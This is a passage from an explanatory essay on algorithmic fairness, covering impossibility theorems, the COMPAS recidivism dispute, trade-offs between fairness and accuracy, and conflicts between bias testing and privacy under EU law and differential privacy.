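Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.2 = 0.2(x − y), so x − y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0, which means everyone's score is exactly right. If the base rates had been equal, the two lines would have been identical, and subtracting them would have put no constraint on x or y.

The two exceptions are not much help in practice. Nobody predicts loan repayment or crime perfectly. When base rates are equal, a lender can always meet the conditions by giving everybody the same score, but that score is useless for choosing between applicants. More informative scores may also exist. The theorem applies however someone arrives at the scores, so a loan officer who estimates probabilities by intuition faces the same constraint as an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet the conditions only when base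 rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove a broader result that holds even with equal base rates. If the two groups' data differ in any way, a system that satisfies every criterion on a finite list will violate some other criterion. Satisfying such a list therefore cannot guarantee that a system is fair to both groups. But the violated criterion is a mathematical construction, and people may have no reason to care about it.

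### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The score is based on a questionnaire that covers topics such as past arrests, employment and housing, but not race. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the news organisation obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with arrest records. A positive prediction here is a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, so a false positive harms the defendant.

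| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, scored 5 or more (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, scored 4 or less (false-negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those who scored 5 or more, reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, reanalysed the data and rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the scores satisfied predictive parity.

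Each side was broadly right about its own criterion. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity over a wide range of cut-offs, but had unequal error rates throughout. The identity implies that if COMPAS had had a predictive value of 63% and a true-positive rate of 72% for both groups, as it did for Black defendants, differing base rates alone would still have produced false-positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 27% for White defendants. Northpointe could not have removed that gap without predicting better or making either the predictive values or the true-positive rates unequal.

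*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a processing error in ProPublica's data that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values substantially but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the finding that these error rates differed by race still holds. ProPublica also counted a new arrest as reoffending. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

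To show what unequal error rates could mean for defendants, Chouldechova imagined a rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between groups by

(maximum − minimum) × difference in false-positive rates.

If a high score led to 12 months in prison and a low score to none, then by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in prison, on average, than White defendants who would not. But if a high score led to extra help, as it does with some tools used to supervise people after release, the same difference in error rates would direct more help to Black defendants. We therefore can't tell from the statistics alone which group is worse off.

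### Whether fairness requires all of the criteria

The theorems show that certain equations cannot all hold at once. This is a moral conflict only if fairness requires more than one of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, suggested that the theorems mainly reveal conflicts between criteria that were already problematic. Long similarly objected in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that speaking of a trade-off between calibration and equal false-positive rates assumes that both capture something important, which philosophers had not examined.

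Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the most detailed argument against the assumption. He lists eleven criteria from the literature and looks for a perfectly fair predictor that violates them. In his example, each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores which room the person is in, and no other method can be expected to predict better.

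Suppose that room A happens to contain 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B contains 10 with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land in line with their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The false-positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false-negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. Demographic parity also fails, because the predictor predicts heads for 12 people in A and 10 in B. Of the eleven criteria, only calibration holds. The errors fall more heavily on room B only because its coins are closer to 50% and so harder to predict.

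Since nobody in either room has suffered unfairness, Hedden concludes that the other ten criteria are not necessary for fairness. If he is right, the theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan does not describe a conflict within fairness, because a calibrated score can violate their other two conditions without being unfair. He accepts that a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong. He admits that calibration can conflict with another plausible requirement, that a predictor should not use group membership. If the coins have no labels, and every coin has a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B, a prediction must use the room to be calibrated. In that case he would be inclined to give up the ban on using group membership.

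Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that the example covers the wrong kind of prediction. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to measure their risk, so it has to estimate that risk from the records of similar people. This may infringe a person's right to be treated as an individual, so fairness may demand further safeguards, possibly including equalised odds. Viganò and colleagues agree that the criteria are not necessary for every fair prediction, but they deny that the coin example shows anything about systems like COMPAS.

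The reply identifies a real gap, but it does not establish that equalised odds is a requirement. Hedden has a second version of the case, in which a calibrated algorithm predicts an ordinary behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and people are assigned to the rooms at random. Such an algorithm could well rely on data about other people, and it still seems fair to both rooms. Neither version includes a group that has suffered discrimination, which may have shaped the features the algorithm uses. Hedden concedes this difference but thinks a single fair counterexample is enough, because he concludes only that the criteria are not necessary for fairness.

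Calibration has critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker requirement called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies and which can hold alongside equalised odds even in non-trivial cases.

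Even if Hedden is right about predictions, much of the conflict reappears when someone acts on them. He distinguishes a fair prediction from a just decision, and would often prefer to correct injustice outside the algorithm, for example through the tax system or different risk thresholds for different groups. Where that is impossible, he thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm. Its designers would then have to weigh the accuracy and fairness of its predictions against their effects on people. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is even more sceptical of the statistical approach, and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have only a nebulous relationship with what happens to people.

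### Meeting the criteria approximately

Few organisations need the rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how much becomes possible if each measure may differ slightly between groups. For false-positive rates, false-negative rates and overall accuracy, they calculated the share of all possible combinations of the two error rates that can satisfy the three criteria together:

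4t/d − 4t²/d²,

where t is the tolerance and d is the difference in base rates. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and base rates 20 points apart, the share is 1 − 0.25, or 75%. This is a generous measure, because it includes useless predictors, such as one that is wrong half the time about everybody.

They then replaced accuracy with predictive value and used real data from Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes records and the US census. Combining each outcome with each sensitive attribute gave 32 cases. In 29 of them, at least one selection of people met all three criteria within a small margin, even though 30% of the people in it were selected wrongly. The criteria were easier to meet together when base rates were similar or close to 50%. For long commutes in New York, base rates differed by up to 21 points between racial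 groups, and the criteria could be met by selecting anywhere from 5% to 55% of the sample. For one Ukrainian exam, 4% of girls and 11% of boys had the outcome, and no selection met all three criteria.

These results show that fair selections exist, but not that anyone can find them. Bell and colleagues gave their optimiser the true outcomes, which no lender has when it makes a decision. They acknowledge that finding a suitable model is a separate problem.

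Better prediction makes the task easier. Suppose the lender had a model good enough to approve 540 people in group A, of whom 54 default, and 400 in group B, of whom 60 default. The predictive values would be 90% and 85%, the true-positive rates 81% and 85%, and the false-positive rates 13.5% and 10%. The groups would differ by at most 5 points on each measure. Approval rates would still be 54% and 40%, far from demographic parity.

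Matsui Smola and Smola calculated how much inequality a useful decision must involve if demographic parity and equalised odds both matter. For yes-or-no decisions, their limit is

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in approval rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates.

The left-hand side measures how well the decisions separate people who would repay from people who would default. When the lender set both false-positive rates at 20%, this was 80 − 20 = 60 points. With base rates 20 points apart, the two gaps on the right must add up to at least 60 × 0.2 = 12 points. The lender was exactly at this limit, because its error rates were equal and its approval rates, 56% and 44%, were 12 points apart. If the base rates had been 5 points apart, the minimum would have been 3 points. The researchers tested three methods for removing group information from data, including the one by Zemel's team, on COMPAS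 and two sets of income data. All the results were within the limit, most by a wide margin, so the methods usually gave up more than the theorem requires.

Another way round the theorems is to change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who take into account how an institution will classify them when they choose how to behave. For example, a tax office could equalise its error rates across two groups and then adjust the fines until both groups complied equally often. Equalised odds and predictive parity would then both hold. But the office might have to fine one group more than the other for the same finding, which many people would consider more plainly unjust than unequal error rates. Penn and Patty show that equal fines are sometimes enough, though not in general.

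### Consequences for the single-objective view

The theorems count most heavily against the one-metric reading, on which a single measure captures bias. The lender's policies undermine one defence of this reading, that the different measures rise and fall together, because equalising the false-positive rates widened the gap in predictive value from zero to 13 points. A defender can still argue that only one criterion is a genuine requirement of fairness, most obviously by drawing on Hedden's argument for calibration. But Hedden thinks it highly unlikely that designers should aim simply to satisfy one statistical criterion, because they are also responsible for the consequences.

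The one-formula reading is easier to defend. A lender can weight the violations of each criterion, add them up and minimise the total. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the total will not reach zero if the formula includes conflicting criteria, so the weights affect who gets a loan. A lender choosing between the two policies would approve 600 and 400 people if it gave predictive parity enough weight, and 560 and 440 if it gave equalised odds enough weight. Matsui Smola and Smola describe this as spending an unfairness budget, and suggest that the best way to spend it depends on the setting. A court might put equal error rates first, while an employer might care more about selecting from each group at the same rate, and the theorem does not determine which criterion either should prioritise.

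The no-judgement reading is difficult to defend because the best-ranked option will usually violate some reasonable criterion. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside narrow exceptions, any set of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". An organisation that uses the scores should be able to explain why it accepts the criticism that applies to them. The milder form of this reading, in which people settle the balance once and then leave the optimiser alone, also overlooks changes in base rates. How much of one kind of fairness an organisation must give up for another depends on the difference in base rates between groups, and base rates change, sometimes because people respond to the system itself. A balance that seemed reasonable when the groups' base rates were 20 points apart may be needlessly unequal when they are 5 points apart.

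## Fairness and accuracy

The impossibility theorems concern conflicts between definitions of fairness. A more familiar claim is that fairness conflicts with accuracy, so a court or lender that wants equal treatment must accept more mistakes. A short proof seems to support this claim, but it does not show how many extra mistakes result, if any.

### The cost of a constraint

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, presents the proof in terms of sets. Let H be all the models that a developer could choose, and let C be the ones that meet some constraint, such as equal approval rates. Every model in C is also in H, so

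lowest error in C ≥ lowest error in H.

The most accurate model that meets a fairness constraint cannot be more accurate than the most accurate model overall, but they may be the same model. The same is true of any other restriction on the choice of model, such as a ban on using postcodes. To find out how much accuracy a fairness constraint sacrifices, if any, we need to know something about the people and the data.

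### Groups that are harder to predict

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) proves that requiring equal error rates across groups can greatly reduce accuracy when one group is unavoidably hard to predict. Suppose that 20% of patients have a form of a disease that is difficult to diagnose. Even the best possible model misdiagnoses 10% of them and 2% of everyone else, so its average error is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

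Let p be the hard group's share of the population, e its error rate, and r everyone else's error rate divided by e. Then

average error = p × e + (1 − p) × r × e = e × [p + (1 − p) × r].

Under exact equality, r is 1, so the term in square brackets is also 1. No model can then bring the average error, e, below 10%.

| Requirement | Hard group's error | Everyone else's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
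| None (best possible model) | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Everyone else's error is half the hard group's | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Exact equality | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Than states the result as a simpler bound. When r is 1 or less, the average error is at least r times the hard group's unavoidable error. The bound is 5% for the middle row, where the true minimum is 6%, and exactly 10% for the last row.

Than uses a ratio because the same absolute gap can matter more when errors are rare. Groups with error rates of 51% and 50% face almost the same risk, but a group with an error rate of 2% faces twice the risk of a group with a rate of 1%.

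The theorem covers any non-negative loss, but it uses the same loss to measure both performance and fairness, so in practice it is a theorem about equal error rates. It would not apply to demographic parity, where the loss would be the approval rate. The theorem requires a loss that no model can reduce to zero, and a lender can reduce the approval rate to zero by approving nobody.

Than also considers shortages of data. Suppose one group contains 2,000 kinds of people, each with its own correct answer, and the developer has only 1,000 records. At least half of those kinds are missing from the records, so the model can only guess about them and will, on average, be wrong about at least a quarter of the group. If the other group is easy to learn, the developer can equalise the error rates only by adding needless mistakes for that group. This is a worst case, because in most real data similar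 people have similar outcomes.

A model that is too simple to fit one group well faces the same bound as a model of an unpredictable group, but in the first case a better model could remove the problem. This leaves open how severe any of these effects are in real applications.

### Levelling down

Exact equality helps nobody in the diagnosis example. The harder-to-diagnose group's error rate is still 10%, and everyone else's has risen from 2% to 10%. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), and focus on cases where making the better-served group worse off doesn't help the other group. The lender's £40,000 policy also levelled down by turning away 200 good applicants from group A. Many fairness methods allow this because they measure only the gap between groups, which a developer can close by improving results for one group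 or worsening them for the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms people arbitrarily where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine. They also think it shows a lack of equal concern, adds to stigma and fails to achieve the aims of equality law. Several theories of justice reject it too. Prioritarians, for example, give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, who gain nothing from levelling down. Someone who values equality for its own sake could still see some good in it, but Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that developers can rarely justify it in practice.

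A proposed alternative to exact equality is "levelling up", which sets a minimum standard for every group. A hospital might require an error rate of no more than 10% in each group. The best possible model already meets this standard, so the requirement doesn't raise the average error, whereas exact equality raises it by 6.4 points.

Helping the worst-off group can still make other results worse, but the group gains something in return. Suppose the hospital has to use one simple model for everybody. It can choose a model with error rates of 15% for the hard group and 2% for the rest, or one with 10% and 4%. The second model raises the average error from 4.6% to 5.2% but lowers the hard group's error rate by 5 percentage points. Similarly, a cancer screening programme can find more of the cases in a badly served group by testing more people, but this also produces more false alarms. Mittelstadt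 and colleagues accept that this kind of trade-off can be worthwhile.

### Measured costs in courts and public services

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) gave a well-known estimate of a large loss from fairness constraints in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They used a sample of 3,377 Black and White defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data, but trained their own model, without race, to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years.

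"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) proves that the rule that best balances public safety against the cost of detention uses a single risk threshold for everybody. If the threshold were set to detain 30% of defendants, the rule would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among defendants who did not later commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants.

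Corbett-Davies and colleagues then imposed three fairness requirements, one at a time. The number of detainees stayed the same, so the court had to release a higher-risk person for each additional low-risk person it detained. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Requirement | Share of detainees whom the safety-only rule would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
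|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative, so a 9% increase means 109 violent crimes instead of 100. They also include only immediate effects and exclude, for example, how detention affects a person's later life.

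Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
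- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in the state of San Salvador
- a hypothetical scheme to help 1,000 school fundraising projects in the United States

The researchers measured accuracy by precision, also called positive predictive value, and defined fairness as an equal true-positive rate across groups. To achieve this, they used past data to set a separate score threshold for each group, then tested the thresholds on later data.

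In the mental health programme, the unadjusted model's true-positive rate was about 50% higher for White people than for others, and in the school programme the disparity reached 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

The two teams used different fairness criteria and measured different kinds of loss, so their results do not contradict each other. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists may also keep losses small. When a programme can help only a few people, those just above and just below the threshold are all quite likely to need help, so swapping some of them loses little. They expect larger losses where a programme selects more people, or where the data predict much less well for one group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues set the detention rate at 30% of defendants, which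 may partly explain their larger estimates.

### Recent evidence from property taxes and lending

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studies US property taxes, which depend on an official estimate of each home's value. Officials tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax. The researchers counted a set of valuations as fairer when it showed less of this tendency. Their data covered 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023 in 95% of US counties.

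In one experiment, researchers trained two models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three facts about each property and the other with up to twelve more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In another experiment, they added census data about neighbourhoods to the existing official valuations in 1,619 counties. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of those, and the other nine had trade-offs.

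Extra information helps because an official who knows little about a home will guess close to the average. Suppose two homes, worth $100,000 and $300,000, look identical in the county's records, and the official values both at $200,000. The owner of the cheaper home then pays twice the right amount of tax. If the records showed that the cheaper home was badly built, the valuations could be more accurate and fairer.

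Smith and colleagues describe how more accurate valuations can make a property tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their valuations at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can correct errors, but they mostly lower the tax on expensive homes.

The experiments added data to fairly crude valuations rather than forcing the best available model to be fairer, so they do not show that counties could always make valuations fairer without a trade-off. The researchers acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where officials already value homes about as well as possible.

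Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a modest trade-off between fairness and accuracy in 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Alcarva measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. One fairness measure was the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. Under the US rule of thumb that Zafar's team used, this ratio should be at least 0.8.

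A simple model had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67, even though it did not use sensitive attributes. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but less equal, with a ratio of 0.58. Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders proposed for training data, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, 2.7 points below the unadjusted neural network.

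Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. That seems right for this lender, but AUC does not measure how much money the lender would lose, and losing a point of AUC could matter a great deal to a business with thin profit margins.

### Why the cost can vanish

Making a model fairer may not make it less accurate, partly because many different models can be about equally accurate. Suppose a charity can help 100 people. It has 60 applicants with a 90% chance of needing help and another 100 with a 50% chance. It should select the first 60, of whom it can expect 54 to need help. Any 40 it adds from the second group will bring the expected total to 74. The charity can therefore choose the 40 that make its selection most equal across groups without reducing the expected number of correct choices. Fazelpour argues more generally that models with nearly the same error can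 differ substantially in fairness, so nobody should assume in advance that a fairness constraint will greatly reduce accuracy.

Developers can also wrongly blame fairness for a loss of accuracy caused by a poor method. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compares several methods by plotting accuracy against the gap in approval rates. A better method loses less accuracy for the same reduction in the gap.

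Biased labels can make fairness appear to reduce accuracy when it does not. Suppose an employer has records of 100 applicants, in which managers wrongly marked five capable women as unsuitable. Measured against those records, a model that reproduces every label scores 100%, and a model that judges everyone correctly scores 95%. The fairer model appears five percentage points less accurate, though it makes no mistakes. Kamiran and Calders acknowledged this problem but still measured accuracy against the recorded labels.

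A group's high error rate may also come from missing data rather than from its members being harder to predict. If better tests reduced the hard-to-diagnose group's error from 10% to 4%, requiring exactly equal error rates would raise the lowest achievable average error from 2.4% to 4%, an increase of 1.6 percentage points instead of 6.4. But collecting more data costs money and may intrude on people's privacy.

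### From properties of models to values

Even a real trade-off between a model's measured accuracy and its measured fairness may not be a trade-off between accurate decisions and fair ones. Fazelpour criticises the common assumption that these measurements correspond directly to the values behind them. The assumption can fail because of validity, compositionality or dynamics.

A measurement is valid if it captures what people care about. If the people who label social media posts are more likely to call a post toxic when it comes from a marginalised group, a model can score well by making the same mistake. A model that agreed less with those labels could be both fairer and better at detecting toxic posts. The hospital algorithm that used spending in place of illness had a similar fault. Fazelpour suggests that an apparent trade-off is a reason to check the data and the choice of target before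 choosing a balance.

Compositionality concerns how a model works as one part of a larger system. Suppose a radiologist misreads 6 of 100 scans. Model A misreads the same six. Model B misreads ten, but all of them are scans that the radiologist finds easy. If the radiologist knows when to overrule the model, the pair makes six mistakes with model A and none with model B, even though model B is less accurate on its own.

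People may also correct a model's bias or add to it, so the model's own accuracy and fairness are not enough to predict those of the final decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment on parole decisions. When participants received explanations about fairness, their decisions to deny parole were more accurate than with AI assistance or no assistance. The explanations also reduced differences by race and sex in accuracy and false-positive rates. The difference in false-negative rates fell significantly for sex but not for race.

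The effects of making a decision fairer can change over time. Research on workplace teams suggests that adding diversity can reduce the performance of a very uniform team but improve that of an already mixed one. An employer who accepts an early loss for the sake of equal representation may therefore gain later. By contrast, if a lender equalises approval rates by lending to people who cannot repay, their defaults will damage their credit records and may leave their group worse off than before.

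In US discrimination law, an employer can sometimes defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it serves a legitimate business aim that no alternative would adequately serve. Fazelpour argues that a graph of a model's accuracy against its fairness is not enough to show this, and that the employer would also need evidence about how staff use the model and how its effects change over time.

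A trade-off between fairness and accuracy in a model is weak evidence that the two values conflict. There is equally little reason to assume that they agree, because a model that looks fair and accurate in testing can still lead to unfair or inaccurate decisions once people use it.

### Measures as proxies

Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) are more sceptical. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, they deliberately avoid discussing trade-offs with accuracy, and they regard the standard measures of fairness, privacy and transparency as imperfect proxies for human values. They cite research in which people who understood demographic parity better tended to like it less.

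Datta and colleagues have similar doubts about accuracy. The labels in a dataset often stand for something that nobody can measure directly, such as a person's risk of reoffending, and a lender cannot check whether the people it refused would have repaid. They also worry that data scientists who see fairness and accuracy as a zero-sum game will have little reason to look for a better way to set up the problem.

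The objection that outcomes are measured imperfectly weakens the reassuring results as well as the alarming ones. Corbett-Davies's team used arrests as a proxy for violent crime, and Rodolfa's team used future jail bookings to decide who most needed mental health outreach. An imperfect measure can still be useful. Obermeyer's team found the bias in the hospital algorithm by comparing its scores with better measures of health, and a missed diagnosis harms a patient even if doctors disagree about exactly how to define the illness.

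### The conflict that remains

Better models and data cannot remove every conflict between fairness and accuracy. Suppose a lender has a perfect model and two groups of applicants of equal size, and that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. If the lender approves half of each group instead of exactly those who would repay, at least 10% of its decisions will be wrong, by the formula that Kamiran and Calders proved.

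A perfect model satisfies equalised odds, and perfect valuations would produce a proportional property tax. This may help explain why accuracy and fairness rose together in the property-tax experiments, whereas Alcarva's neural network was more accurate than the simple model but had less equal approval rates. Anyone who agrees with Hedden that fairness does not require demographic parity can deny that the lender gains any fairness by giving up accuracy, but then has to defend the unequal approval rates.

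Trade-offs also appear with ordinary, imperfect models. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) tests a simple classifier whose fairness adjustment can be set to any strength from 0 to 1. High settings sometimes reduced accuracy. The best balance was usually between 0.3 and 0.7, but it varied with the dataset and the sensitive attribute. These results concern only one method, so they are weak evidence about what others could achieve.

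Fazelpour accepts that conflicts between accuracy and fairness will still arise, and adds that looking beyond the model can reveal new ones. For example, giving affected people more say in a system's design can improve decisions but also delay them.

The Broward County estimates probably describe this kind of lasting conflict, since most people at risk from additional violent crime are not the defendants who benefit from more equal detention rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that social services or supervision outside jail for released defendants might do more good than adjusting an algorithm. If these measures are unavailable or insufficient, officials still have to decide how much additional crime, if any, to accept in exchange for equal detention rates.

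## Fairness and privacy

Better data can make a system both fairer and more accurate, but collecting it can intrude on people's privacy. Fairness and privacy can conflict when measuring bias requires personal data, when noise added to protect privacy hides small groups, or when a fairer model reveals more about the people in its training data. These conflicts have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

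### Collecting sensitive data to test for bias

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) gives an example based on a real Dutch audit. A government agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and uses an AI system to look for students who falsely claim to have moved out. The system uses a student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home. Together these may predict ethnicity, so the system could flag some ethnic groups far more often than others. To check whether it does, the agency needs to know the students' ethnicity. Official figures on ethnicity by postcode are probably not good enough, because they describe everyone in an area and not just students with grants.

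The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans most processing of "special categories" of personal data. These include disability, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. EU law forbids discrimination on any of these six grounds. An organisation can ask people for explicit consent to process such data, but consent is often invalid when the organisation has power over them.

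Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for detecting and correcting bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a, which covers more organisations and systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Article 10(5), as passed in 2024 | Article 4a, from 2026 |
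|---|---|---|
| Who may use the exception | Providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name | Providers and deployers, who use a system in their work |
| Which systems it covers | High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing | High-risk systems and other AI systems and models |
| Safeguards | Strict necessity and six conditions | The same |

The six conditions are demanding. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data, control who sees them, and keep them from other parties. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if their retention period ends, and record why it needed them. Van Bekkum explains that EU courts consider a measure strictly necessary only if no less intrusive one would work, so a lender that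 can detect bias with 2,000 customers' records should not collect everyone's. Strict necessity may be hard to show, because the Act doesn't define bias and methods of preventing discrimination are still immature.

The wider scope should help developers such as the maker of a Dutch dating app, an example van Bekkum mentions. National authorities had required the developer to remove bias from its algorithm, but the original exception did not apply because dating apps are not high-risk systems.

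Disability campaigners at EDF (2026) objected to the proposal because it made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. Under the final text, the new permission for deployers and for other systems creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have that obligation, but the same law postponed it. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The EU's data protection bodies were more concerned about the permission itself. The National Law Review reports that they advised keeping it strictly necessary and clearly limited.

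This conflict depends largely on the law. An EU company did not need the exception to test for bias by age or sex, and the 2026 amendment changed what it may do about ethnicity without any change in technology. But the restrictions exist for good reasons. In slides for an earlier talk, van Bekkum (2023) listed the risks of data breaches, unforeseen new uses and a chilling effect on the people whose data an organisation collects.

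### Testing for bias on encrypted data

Secure multi-party computation can reduce these risks. It lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) proposed that a company and a regulator use it to certify that a model is fair, train a fair model or verify a decision. Users need not reveal their sensitive attributes, and the company need not disclose its model (*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, 2021).

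*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) describes a version for hiring. A trusted third party splits each candidate's sensitive attribute into two shares, adding a secret random number to make one and subtracting it to make the other. Suppose a firm and an auditor want to know how many of three rejected candidates are women.

| Candidate | Woman (1 = yes) | Random number | Firm's share | Auditor's share |
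|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 38 | −36 |
| Second | 0 | −12 | −12 | 12 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| Total | 2 | | 32 | −28 |

If the random numbers come from a wide enough range, a single share reveals almost nothing about a candidate. But when the firm and the auditor add their totals and halve the result, the random numbers cancel out: (32 − 28) ÷ 2 = 2. More complicated fairness measures also need multiplication and division. *PrivFair* (2022), a software library for such audits, supports both and protects against participants who break the procedure's rules.

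In the hiring scheme, candidates still have to volunteer their data and trust the third party, which sees the data before splitting it. If a firm hires 20 of 100 women, and 18 of the 20 hired volunteer their data but only 24 of the 80 rejected do, the audit will show that the firm hired 43% of women (18 of 42) when the true figure is 20%.

European law adds a further difficulty because Article 4a forbids other parties from accessing the sensitive data. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may still receive anonymised data from a body that collected it lawfully, such as a national statistics office, but may not create a platform for sharing data. The article's wording does not make clear whether giving another party a share of the data that looks like a random number counts as access.

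Synthetic data imitate the statistical patterns of real records, but creating them usually requires a sample of real sensitive data. The more closely they resemble that sample, the less privacy they offer. VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* concludes that privacy-preserving approaches to bias testing remain understudied.

Encrypted computation also protects only the inputs to a calculation, not the result. If a firm reports that 12 rejected candidates have a disability, and then reports 13 after rejecting one more person, anyone who knows who that person was can tell that they have a disability.

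### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding randomness to the answer. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data barely changes what a system outputs. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as publishing a count with some noise added. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

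Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's presence can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) describes the standard method for counts as adding a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which peaks at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the noise, is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. That is 1.4% of a count of 1,000 but 141% of a count of 10, so a group of ten could easily appear as 24 people or minus 4.

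Sampling error, the variation that comes from which people happen to be in the data, already makes estimates for small groups less reliable. Watson's formulas show that the error from privacy noise grows faster than sampling error as groups shrink. The table assumes that the true approval rate is 50% and that an auditor who knows each group's size estimates the rate after adding noise to the number of approvals.

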